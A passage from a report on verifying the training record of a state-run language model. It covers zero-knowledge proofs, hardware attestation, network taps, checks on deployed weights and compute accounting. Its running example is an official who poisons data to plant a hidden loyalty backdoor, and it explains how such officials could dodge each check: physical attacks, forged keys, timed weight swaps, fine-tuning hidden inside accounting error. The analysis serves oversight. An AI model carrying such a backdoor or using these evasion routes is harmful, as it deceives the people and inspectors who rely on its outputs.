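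Their other assumptions suit a commercial contract better than an investigation of a suspected government. They trust the customer to supply honest data, but in a state program the customer may have chosen the poisoned documents. They assume that most of the committee is honest, and they do not try to keep the data private during a check. They did not test reinforcement learning.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

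Members of parliament, foreign governments and the public may have good reason to doubt a state's account of its model but no right to see classified training data. With most of the methods above, they would have to trust people with clearance. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers used in it. The prover attaches a mathematical proof to the result, and anyone can check it with little computing.

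According to Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, existing proofs of training show that the final model came from a committed dataset and a random seed through the stated series of updates. A program could produce one in three stages:

1. It commits to the data, the starting weights and the training rules.
2. For every update, it proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and a committed batch of data.
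3. It combines these proofs into one short proof that covers the whole run.

Unlike random repetition, this leaves no step unchecked, so an official could not hide 250 undisclosed documents in any of the 100,000 steps.

#### How the proof works

Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain sumcheck, a method that lets a prover show that such a sum is right without the verifier adding it up. In each round, the prover sends a short formula that must agree with the previous claim, the verifier replies with a random number, and the number of remaining terms is halved. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A prover who starts with a false total must keep making up formulas to support it without knowing the next random number, and will almost certainly fail.

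Some operations in a model are hard to express as sums and products. For these, the parties agree on a table of inputs and their correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table. The prover commits to all the secret values beforehand and adds random values so that the proof doesn't reveal them.

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs take so many computing resources. AI chips are designed for 8- or 16-bit numbers, while some proofs use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Proving one fine-tuning step for a seven-billion-parameter model takes 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fits on one GPU only because the software processes the layers one after another.

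#### The largest proofs so far

*zkDL* (2023) claimed to present the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training, and made proving more efficient by combining the proofs for different layers and steps. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built the proof one iteration at a time, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. Their system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each iteration for VGG-11, an image classifier.

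*VeriLoRA* (2025) covers models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, the largest in Xia and colleagues' survey of training proofs. Proving one training step took 122 to 249 seconds on a single data-center GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The steps used low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. No proof in the survey covers the full training of a large language model.

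If the example's program could prove its pretraining at the same ratio, doing so would occupy the original cluster for about 270 years. Proving a single segment, which took 2.4 hours to train, would take 100 days. Proving fine-tuning is more realistic. At 249 seconds per step, a GPU could prove 1,000 steps of fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model in under three days, so a smaller ministry model could come with such a proof.

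*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that also proves compliance with rules about the data, such as a limit on how much may come from one source. Proving a step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on two to four GPUs, and checking a proof took less than 0.2 seconds. With a system like this, a program could prove to a committee without security clearances that no document came from the interior ministry. The committee would still have to trust whoever recorded the sources of the documents.

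Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zero-knowledge proofs can extend to the largest models. Liu and Sharma describe their work as a formal sketch that depends on dedicated hardware, so a state program cannot use it yet. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking random samples of committed records in isolated rooms, and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" for when they mature.

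#### Proving a property of the finished model

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished weights instead of proving every update. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses a set of texts, then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts without revealing the weights. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, the proof took 131 seconds, although this figure covers the main operations separately, not a complete proof of the whole model.

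An opposition politician without clearance could use this to test the national model on passages about the minister, and the program could not substitute a cleaner model after seeing them. But the proof doesn't show which data or training steps produced the weights. If the model has a backdoor, the results will look normal unless the test passages happen to include its trigger.

#### What a proof leaves open

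Someone with clearance still has to examine the committed documents. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), zero-knowledge proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, because the public method of checking them contains it. A state that regards its training methods as secret might therefore refuse to produce such a proof.

Ordinary training uses floating-point numbers, but the systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model to integers or a similar format before producing a proof. Unless the program trained the model in that format from the start, the proof covers a close copy of the original calculation, and the verifier again has to allow for small numerical differences.

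Human ratings pose a different problem, because no calculation can show what a person would have answered. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover every computation that depends on outside answers, such as human judgments or web pages, but become possible if whoever supplies each answer signs it. A program could therefore include ratings in a proof if its raters signed them. An uncleared committee could then verify that the program used the signed ratings, but not whether someone had told the raters to favor the minister.

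## Hardware that signs a statement of what it ran

A zero-knowledge proof of every training step would occupy the example's cluster for centuries, and rerunning a sample of training segments misses most small tampering. Attestation can cover every step with much less computation than a proof. Each machine that trains the model uses a key in its hardware to sign a statement of the software and data it loaded, and the reviewer can check the signature years later. But she has to trust the hardware, which may belong to the state she is investigating.

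### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The operator of a computer can always claim that it runs only approved software. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk by the head of an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, makes the point that this is worthless to a customer who distrusted the operator in the first place. Attestation replaces the operator's word with a signature from a chip. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes the process for one common kind of security chip:

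1. The chip leaves the factory with a secret key, from which it derives a second key for signing reports.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware (the built-in software that starts the machine) up to the operating system. Engineers call this measurement. The chip keeps the results in a small set of registers.
3. On request, the chip signs a report of the register values, called a quote.
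4. A checker confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, then compares the values with those that the approved software should produce.

Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only have the chip combine the hash of the next component with the current value:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of next component)

This is a hash chain, like the one in a simple log. If someone replaces the operating system with a malicious version, its hash enters the register before it runs, and it cannot remove the hash afterwards. The checker also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

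A measurement describes a program as it was when the machine loaded it, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in the running program can change what it does without changing any register. The report also omits any component that nobody measures, such as a script that fetches more documents halfway through the run.

### Security chips, protected processors and confidential GPUs

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip of the kind just described, and according to Aguirre and Millet most servers have one. It records hashes of the software that starts the machine, and programs can add hashes of other files, such as a dataset. But it does not isolate anything, so an administrator with full control of the machine can still alter a running program's memory. The TPM also does not monitor GPU calculations.

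A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can hide a customer's calculation from the cloud company that owns the machine and sign a report that it ran the customer's code. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. With TDX, the processor measures the virtual machine at launch, and programs inside it can add hashes of their inputs and results to the report. The protection does not cover files on disk or an ordinary GPU.

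Most training computation runs on GPUs, so they need protection too, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out. Some newer GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have a confidential-computing mode in which the GPU signs a report of its own firmware and settings and exchanges encrypted data with the protected virtual machine. A reviewer needs both this report and the virtual machine's, because only the virtual machine can measure the training data and the training program.

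| Hardware | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TPM | Software loaded at startup, and any files that programs choose to add | Changes to memory afterwards, and work on the GPUs |
| TEE | The protected program or virtual machine, and any inputs and results it adds | Files on disk until the program reads them, and ordinary GPUs |
| GPU in confidential-computing mode | The GPU's own firmware and settings | The data and the training program |

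*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combined the last two to attest a training run on one server with an Intel processor and a single H100. Training data is usually too large for the protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk. The operator could change a document there after the software has hashed it but before the model trains on it, so PAL\*M hashes each document as it reads it.

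Training software reads documents in random order, so an ordinary hash chain would differ each time. PAL\*M instead converts each document, joined to its position in the dataset, into a very large number and multiplies these numbers together. The product is the same whatever order the documents are read in, but it changes if the operator alters a document or replaces it with another. It does not record the training order, so the reviewer still needs the random seed. The signed report for a training run contains this product and the hashes of the settings, the model's design and the finished weights.

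Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch and fine-tuned three models of up to eight billion parameters. They report that attestation took up less than 11 percent of the time for common operations. A task that did little except read documents from disk slowed much more, from 332 minutes to 577. Even so, the overhead is tiny compared with that of a zero-knowledge proof of training.

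### Binding thousands of GPUs to one run

Large training runs use thousands of servers, and a signed report from each would only show that each had loaded certain software. The reviewer needs one statement about the whole run. Suppose the example's program used 20,000 GPUs in 2,500 servers. It could build such a statement as follows:

1. Before training, it logs a random number that identifies the run, the public key of every server and the expected measurements of the software.
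2. The servers check each other's reports and exchange data only with servers on the list.
3. At the end of each of the 1,000 segments, every server signs a report with the run number, the segment number and hashes of three things: the documents it used, its share of the weights at the start, and its share at the end.
4. A collecting program arranges the 2,500 reports in a Merkle tree and logs the top hash.

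The reviewer can then check that no server is missing and that segment 421 began with the same weights that segment 420 ended with. The whole run would produce 2.5 million reports. At 10 kilobytes each, they would take up 25 gigabytes, far less than a single checkpoint.

Each server has to be part of this chain because the servers combine their results at every training step, so one rogue server training on poisoned documents could affect weights throughout the model. Servers also break down during long runs. The program has to attest and log every replacement, or an official could bring in a rogue machine as a spare.

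The encrypted connections between servers are another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a client check a genuine server's report and then redirect the connection to a compromised server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected real products, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. If the example's servers relied on the same protocol, one of them could check a genuine neighbor and then receive data from an unattested machine.

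*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a method that uses protected hardware only to check parts of a training run. Ordinary machines do the training, save the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers, and commit to their hashes. A customer later picks certain layers and steps, and a TEE recalculates only those. This suits the TEE's limited memory, but because the method again checks only a sample, an official who tampered with a few steps could escape detection.

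### AICert and the claim about backdoors

Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and Millet, of the security company Mithril Security, built the 2024 prototype that binds fine-tuning data and code to the resulting weights. They called it AICert. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* sets out how it works:

1. AICert rents a virtual machine from a cloud company and starts it with a fixed set of software. The startup measurements go into the TPM's registers.
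2. It hashes the inputs, including the base model and the data, and adds the hashes to register 14.
3. It fine-tunes the model with Axolotl, an open-source training tool.
4. It hashes the resulting weights and adds the hash to register 8.
5. It requests a signed quote of all the registers and turns this into a certificate.

AICert's checking software compares the startup registers with published values. It has no expected values for the hashes of the inputs and outputs, which differ from run to run, so the user has to compare those by hand.

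Suppose the interior ministry used AICert to fine-tune the national model on 50,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. The certificate would be genuine. If the ministry later gave the reviewer only the 49,750 clean examples, their hash would not match the certificate, and she would know AICert had used different data. If it gave her all 50,000, every hash would match, but the model would still have its backdoor.

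Aguirre and Millet's claim that a verifier can use AICert to rule out backdoors goes too far, because they leave the detection of poisoned data to future work. Mithril Security's documentation correctly states that AICert can only certify that a specific piece of code ran on some data, and that users have to verify the content of both themselves.

The prototype works only for fine-tuning, only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with data publicly available online, so a classified program could not use it as it stands. No third party has audited it, and Aguirre and Millet say its robustness is untested. Its figure for the amount of computing comes from the training software, not from a measurement by the chip.

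Mithril Security tells users to check input files other than code from GitHub by comparing hashes made with SHA-1, an old hash function. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An official who prepared the training data could in principle create a clean file and a poisoned one with the same hash, so a government program should use a stronger hash function.

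AICert also shifts the user's trust to the cloud company, which provides the virtual TPM, and to Mithril Security, which wrote the base software and the checking tool. A root of trust is a component that everyone has to trust because nothing else in the system checks it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that serves as the root of trust itself, without depending on a chip. As a neutral observer, the platform hashes the inputs and outputs of every job and signs the resulting bill of materials. In a state program, that would help only if an institution outside the officials' control ran the platform.

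### Four premises and a state that owns the building

The case for believing an attestation rests on four premises:

1. The chip works as its maker claims.
2. Nobody else can sign with the chip's key.
3. The expected values belong to honest software.
4. Nobody has physically interfered with the machine.

If all four assumptions hold, a report with the expected values shows that the machine loaded the software it was supposed to load. Commercial customers can often accept these assumptions because the chipmaker, the cloud company and the software's author are separate businesses, each with a reputation to lose. In a state program, one government may have power over all three.

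A compromised chip is very hard to detect. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of methods for checking chip designs, warns that flaws introduced before manufacture can remain undetected until the chips are in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites another recent survey, which concluded that no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Such an attacker could hide a malicious circuit in a design bought from a supplier or swap a component inside the chip's package, and no software update could repair the damage.

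A government could order a domestic chipmaker to do this in secret. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so an American program would buy its chips from companies under its own government's jurisdiction. A smaller country that buys the same chips has less influence over these companies, but it has to consider whether the American government has influence over them. Altering a chip design takes years and involves many engineers, so a minister is unlikely to do it to hide a few poisoned documents. An intelligence service with a long-term plan is more likely to try it.

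Misusing the signing keys would be easier. Checkers accept a chip's signature because the manufacturer has certified its key. If a government compelled the manufacturer to certify one extra key, the government could use that key to sign reports for a machine that didn't exist. With a virtual TPM, it would only need to pressure the cloud company.

A program can at least prevent anyone who later obtains a key from replacing reports already in the log. To do this, it includes in each report a recent random number from one of the log's outside witnesses and sends the report to all of them immediately. An official who wants to forge a report then needs the key while the run is under way.

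The office that trains the model may also write the training software and publish its hashes as the expected values. It could then tamper with the training without attacking the hardware. If the software contains a line that swaps one document in 80 million, an uncompromised chip will still measure the software correctly, and its report will match the published hashes. The reviewer therefore needs the source code, and a reproducible build to show that the measured program came from it. She also has to check whether the firmware had security flaws that were discovered only later, since a vulnerable version would have matched the expected values at the time.

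Physical interference is the hardest problem for a state program. Since 2025, researchers with physical access to servers have defeated the attestation of Intel and AMD processors, and with it the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, according to SecurityWeek and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

The vendors mainly reply that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice named after one of the attacks, says the new research does not change the company's earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any fixes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also places a different physical attack outside the threat model (the set of attacks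 the product should resist), but announces firmware updates against it. When researchers disclosed a further attack in 2026, both companies again answered that it required physical access, and SC Media reports that a simple software patch is not feasible.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its buildings and would lose customers if its staff tampered with the machines, but much less reasonable when the suspect owns the building, employs the guards and can send in a technician. Chantasantitam and colleagues' PAL\*M also excludes physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another, so it does not solve this problem.

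A program could keep its servers in a building that another institution guards, with seals, cameras and parliamentary inspectors. These safeguards must be in place before the run starts, because a reviewer working years later cannot tell from the signatures alone whether someone opened a server during the run.

Attestation is still useful against people less powerful than the state. A contractor who can change the training software but can't enter the machine hall would have to leave a mismatch in the reports or find a flaw in the approved software. A minister would need hardware specialists to defeat attestation, and each of them could later testify. Su and colleagues call hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary", which is fair even for the commercial contracts they have in mind.

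### Dedicated verification hardware

Several recent proposals would take evidence from separate devices instead of relying on the AI chips to report on themselves. Peigné and colleagues do not propose a new AI chip because they estimate that designing, certifying and installing chips made for verification would take six to ten years. They also object that only a few companies could make such chips, which would be a problem for states that distrust those companies.

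One alternative uses network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without altering it. The developer first commits to the model's design, the data and the starting weights. During training, the GPUs hash selected intermediate results at every step, while the auditor's taps hash the messages between servers. The auditor then challenges the developer to show that the committed procedure produced both sets of hashes. Without the taps, a dishonest developer could invent a consistent set of results for a calculation it never ran.

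An easier version replaces the taps with network cards that attest their own firmware. It could run on existing equipment, but Peigné and colleagues consider it weaker against an attacker who can tamper with firmware or the supply chain. A state can do this, so the program in the example would need the auditor's own taps.

They estimate that the developer's extra work would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. Most of this would come from making the run exactly repeatable. They think a working demonstration is about 36 months away, but they list 13 unsolved problems and have not yet measured the performance they are aiming for. The taps would also miss traffic between GPUs inside the same server.

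The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centers, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include many of the largest current models. It also needs an active auditor, because the developer keeps the weights from only the last 100 or so steps, about 81 terabytes for the Llama model. A reviewer who arrived years later could challenge an older step only if the program had also kept the checkpoints and whatever else was needed to repeat it.

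Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a device at the edge of the data center to hash everything that enters or leaves. The auditor receives only the hashes but can later demand the files behind any of them for examination in a secure facility. The device also alters features of network messages, such as their exact timing, that an operator could use to hide information.

The design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Simple optical splitters let the state see every hash sent to the auditor, so it can confirm that no secrets leak. The two sides generate random numbers together. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

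In the example, the device would keep a hash of the poisoned documents when they arrived from the ministry. The hash would not show whether the model trained on them, and the device would not record documents written inside the data center. The device also works only if someone monitors the building for other cables or radio links leading out. Owning the building would therefore still give the state an advantage, but inspectors would have fewer places to watch than if they had to guard every server.

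*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, describes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. A second processor would share a sealed enclosure with each AI chip and record how much computing the chip did and which data it used. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, if necessary by burning out parts of the circuit. Supporters want the hardware design to be open to inspection, which would reduce dependence on one manufacturer. Peigné and colleagues expect FlexHEG to take even longer than other custom chips, because countries would first have to agree on the design.

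*Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concludes that states could verify many international AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, some of them with existing hardware. The rival governments in such agreements each have their own experts and a strong reason to insist on inspections. A parliament investigating its own executive would have to secure the same access by law before the training began.

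## Whether the record is complete, and whether the deployed model is the recorded one

A record is complete if it leaves out nothing that shaped the model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe checking completeness as checking for omissions. This is harder than checking that a record is unaltered. A reviewer can test a file for changes using only the file and its old hash, but if the program kept no record of a second training run, she has nothing to compare. The archive of the national model could be genuine even if the program had also trained another model without recording it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, encourages companies to publish hashes of their training transcripts, but concedes that this wouldn't prove they had trained no other models.

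The reviewer can start with a narrower question, because she mainly needs to know whether any unrecorded training shaped the model the ministries use. She can use hashes to answer much of that.

### Linking the last checkpoint to the weights in service

The hash of the deployed weights must match the hash of the last logged checkpoint, and each checkpoint must follow from the previous one through recorded training. Suppose an official fine-tunes the finished model on an unlogged machine. If he deploys the result without logging it, the hashes won't match. If he logs it as an extra checkpoint, the reviewer will see the new entry and ask for the data that produced it. If he then gives her false data, repeating that training should produce different weights. It doesn't matter where the secret training happens, because the result must enter service before it can affect the ministries. However,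 the reviewer can still miss a small unreported addition inside a logged segment if she repeats only a sample of the training.

If a program converts the weights for deployment, the deployed model's hash won't match the last checkpoint's, even if the program is honest. Engineers remove the optimizer's state, which reduces the example's 14-terabyte checkpoint to 2 terabytes, and often round the weights further so that the model fits on fewer chips. The program has to log this conversion as a final step, with its code and settings. Conversion takes very little computing compared with training, so the reviewer can convert the last checkpoint herself and compare the hashes. Banerjee and Aarne recommend independent verification that a deployed model matches an authorized checkpoint.

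### A base model altered before the record begins

An official could train a loyal model off the record, use its weights as the starting point of the official run, and log everything honestly from then on, so that every checkpoint follows from the one before it. Shavit describes a similar trick, in which a developer reports one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the previous one ended. The remedy is to require starting weights that the reviewer can recompute from a short seed, for example under the rule from Choi and colleagues. Short seeds can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible sets of weights, so an official has almost no chance of finding a seed that yields a trained model.

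When a state builds on someone else's model, training starts from that model's weights, and the reviewer can compare the hash of the base model with that of the file its developer released. A match rules out tampering by the program before training began, but not a hidden behavior that the original developer put in the model. To rule that out, the reviewer needs the developer's own training record. If the developer is a foreign company that kept no record or won't share it, part of the model's history will remain unknown.

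### Adapters, system prompts and retrieval databases

Officials can also change how a model behaves without touching its weights, by adding other components at deployment:

- An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained separately, that software combines with the model's own.
- A system prompt is a standing text that software places before every user's request.
- A retrieval database is a collection of documents that software searches for passages to add to a request.

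In the example, an adapter could make the model loyal to the minister. A system prompt could tell the model to omit complaints about the interior ministry from its summaries, and a retrieval database could hold only flattering reports. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a malicious system prompt could also contain the password for a backdoor in the weights. An inspector who tested the same weights without that prompt would see normal behavior.

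To close this gap, the program has to log a hash of every component that can affect an answer, and log a new hash whenever one changes. These components include filters and the settings that control how the software chooses each token. An adapter also needs its own training record. A system prompt is easier to review because the reviewer can read it. A retrieval database may change daily, so the program can arrange its documents in a Merkle tree, log the top hash every night and keep the old versions. The reviewer could then find out which documents were available to the model on a given day. She still can't account for live web searches or uploaded files unless the program logs them with each request.

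*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes signed receipts for the work of deployed models. A receipt could show that the model in use had passed a check and that particular safeguards were in place. The receipts would depend on FlexHEG processors, which are still at an early stage.

### A second copy for one agency

A program could give twenty ministries the recorded model and give the security police a different one with a hidden loyalty. Comparison can detect this, as it can detect a split view of a log. Someone independent of the program has to hash the copy each agency uses and check the hash against the log. Agencies could also ask their copies the same questions and compare the answers, but this would probably miss a backdoor.

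The inspector needs a full list of the places where the model runs, but an official can leave one out. Shavit notes that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and monitoring that data center closely. In the example, the model would run in one building, where inspectors could count the copies, and every agency would have to use it over a network.

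If an official has already smuggled out a copy of the model, inspectors may never find it. Baker and colleagues think small deployments could go unnoticed because they fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors. They also doubt that whistleblowers would reliably expose such deployments, because so few people need to take part.

### Checking a model while it runs

An official could pass an inspection with the recorded weights and load different ones the next day. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend periodic checks of models in service against reference hashes. They consider this much easier than checking a model during training, when the weights keep changing and no fixed reference exists. For the national model, a check could work as follows:

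1. The program logs hashes of the weights in the exact form in which the chips hold them. If one copy occupies 32 GPUs, the log contains 32 hashes.
2. An inspector chooses a copy and a time at random.
3. A device that she trusts reads the weights from the GPUs' memory while they are answering requests, and hashes them.
4. She compares the results with the log.

The third step is the hardest. If the server's own software computes the hashes, it could be written to hash a stored copy of the recorded weights while answering requests with different ones. Sending it a fresh random number, as in attestation, would not prevent this. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run the check through a hardware-enforced channel, but that channel would have the same weaknesses as attestation when a state controls the building.

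The timing of checks has to be unpredictable. In Shavit's design, chips save snapshots of their weights at random moments, because a developer could otherwise load false weights just before a scheduled snapshot. Shavit suggests that snapshots could also work for models in service. Suppose the ministry loads different weights for one hour every day, and the inspector checks once a day at a random time. She has a 72 percent chance of catching the swap within 30 days. If the ministry swaps the weights only once, for an hour on the day before an election, her chance is 4 percent.

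By the time the reviewer arrives three years later, officials may have put the recorded weights back, so she also needs evidence of which model produced the earlier answers. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the edge of a data center could provide some, because it would hash the model's requests and answers. A secure facility could then replay a sample of the requests on the recorded model. This works well only if the program can reproduce its answers closely.

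Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of the records were falsely reported, 3,200 random samples would have a 96 percent chance of detecting it, however many records there were. But if the other model handled only one request in 100,000, the same number of samples would have about a 3 percent chance of including one of its requests. The reviewer would have a better chance if she chose requests that mention the minister, provided she has permission to search them.

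### Who would inspect a classified network

Only people with security clearance could inspect the national model. The ministry's technicians have access, but they work for the minister. A national audit office could inspect it if the office had cleared staff and its own equipment. Its inspectors could leave the weights in the building, take out only the hashes, and compare them with the copy of the log that outside witnesses had signed.

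Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the logs of sensors in data centers on site, under the supervision of the data center's owner, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with their measuring devices at nuclear facilities. The owner could also examine a random sample of the sensors to check that they had no unauthorized functions. This would let a ministry protect its secrets without running the check itself.

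Inspection would not require many people. Shavit expects one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year. If the ministries ran 100 copies on 32 GPUs each, four inspectors could check every GPU about once a year, though a swap could easily go unnoticed between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a four-level scheme for AI audits by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The highest level adds destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, which they considered "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

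### Compute accounting

Checks on running models don't reveal what else the program trained. For instance, an unrecorded run could produce a loyal copy for the security police. An inspector can look for such runs through compute accounting, which compares how much computation a site's chips did with how much the record accounts for.

The idea goes back to Shavit, who proposed ruling out a forbidden training run partly by proving which runs took place. In that design, the chips store hashes of weight snapshots. The developer has to supply a training transcript that explains every hash an inspector finds, even if the run was small.

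Later proposals usually count chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and the basic calculation is:

unexplained chip-hours = total active chip-hours − chip-hours explained by verified work

Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Baker and colleagues say the term "compute accounting" originally meant only estimating how much computing a customer had used, and they extended it to include the comparison.

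#### Measuring the total

For cloud companies, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes an audit of allocation logs, billing records and usage data. The provider estimates each customer's computing as:

compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it achieves. The provider adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours billed. A state that owns its machines may have no bills, so an inspector would need other measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), for example, suggests meters inside the chips that count clock cycles. Baker and colleagues suggest an electricity meter for each server, protected by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. The program also has to account for chips it says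 were idle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expects its proposed processor to be able to confirm that they were.

#### Estimating what the record explains

One method from Baker and colleagues estimates the chip-hours the recorded training needed by dividing its number of operations by the number a chip could perform in an hour at good utilization. The estimate depends heavily on what level of utilization the inspector considers good. Utilization ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent across kinds of work, and around 50 percent is common in AI training.

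The main run in the example used 20,000 GPUs for 100 days, or 48 million chip-hours. Suppose the inspector assumes a utilization of 40 percent, but the program secretly reached 41 percent. It would have finished the recorded work in 46.8 million chip-hours and had almost 1.2 million left for something else. If she assumes 50 percent and an honest program managed only 40 percent, 9.6 million chip-hours will wrongly appear to be missing from the record.

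Alternatively, she could estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. But Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they perform more operations than the training strictly requires. A program could claim that it repeated calculations when it was really training another model. A third method is to compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the recorded work should produce. Baker and colleagues warn that a program might be able to imitate the pattern in fewer chip-hours and keep the rest for other work.

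### Fine-tuning within the margin of error

Suppose the inspector can account for all but 1 percent of the chip-hours. This would be very accurate. Baker and colleagues cite a report from Meta that the speed of its Llama 3 training run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Yet 1 percent of a large run is still a great deal of computing:

| Item | Share of the main run | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
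| Main run | 100% | 48,000,000 |
| Accounting error | 1% | 480,000 |
| Secret fine-tuning | 0.01% | 4,800 |
| One pass over 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens | 0.00025% | 120 |

An official could do the secret fine-tuning with 200 GPUs in one day, or 4,800 chip-hours, and could repeat it 100 times within the margin of error. At the main run's chip-hours per token, that would cover 2 billion tokens, or 40 passes over the 50,000 examples. Compute accounting could therefore rule out a second full training run on the site's chips, but not a secret fine-tuning job. This is consistent with the scope of the proposals, since Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months, and Shavit says the 2023 framework does not apply to small-scale training.

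Shavit's snapshots could still catch some fine-tuning, because they record what a chip was working on and not just how long it worked. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, so a job using 200 GPUs for a day would leave about 20. In one version of the design, the chips send hashes of the snapshots to a central server that the inspector trusts, so she would have about 20 hashes that no recorded run could explain. If the hashes stayed on the chips, she would have to inspect more than 2,000 of the 20,000 GPUs for a 90 percent chance of finding evidence of that job. The 120-hour job would have only a 39 percent chance of leaving any snapshots. All this assumes that the official hasn't disabled the logging.

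### Training at an undeclared site

The official could avoid these checks by using chips that the inspector doesn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which parts of an AI treaty become unenforceable as violations require less computing, and concludes that the search for hidden sites fails first. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The 200 GPUs in the example would need about a fiftieth of that power and could fit in 25 servers in an ordinary office building.

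Purchase records would not reliably reveal them either. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A parliamentary inquiry could demand its own government's purchase files and electricity bills, although an intelligence service might keep both secret. If the inquiry finds nothing, it can still look for the result of secret training by hashing the weights and add-ons of every running copy it can locate.

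## What reviewers can find once they hold the true record

Even if the national model's record passes every check, the reviewer still has to find out whether anyone trained the model to favor the former interior minister. Researchers study this kind of problem with auditing games, in which one team hides a behavior in a model and another team looks for it.

### Auditing games

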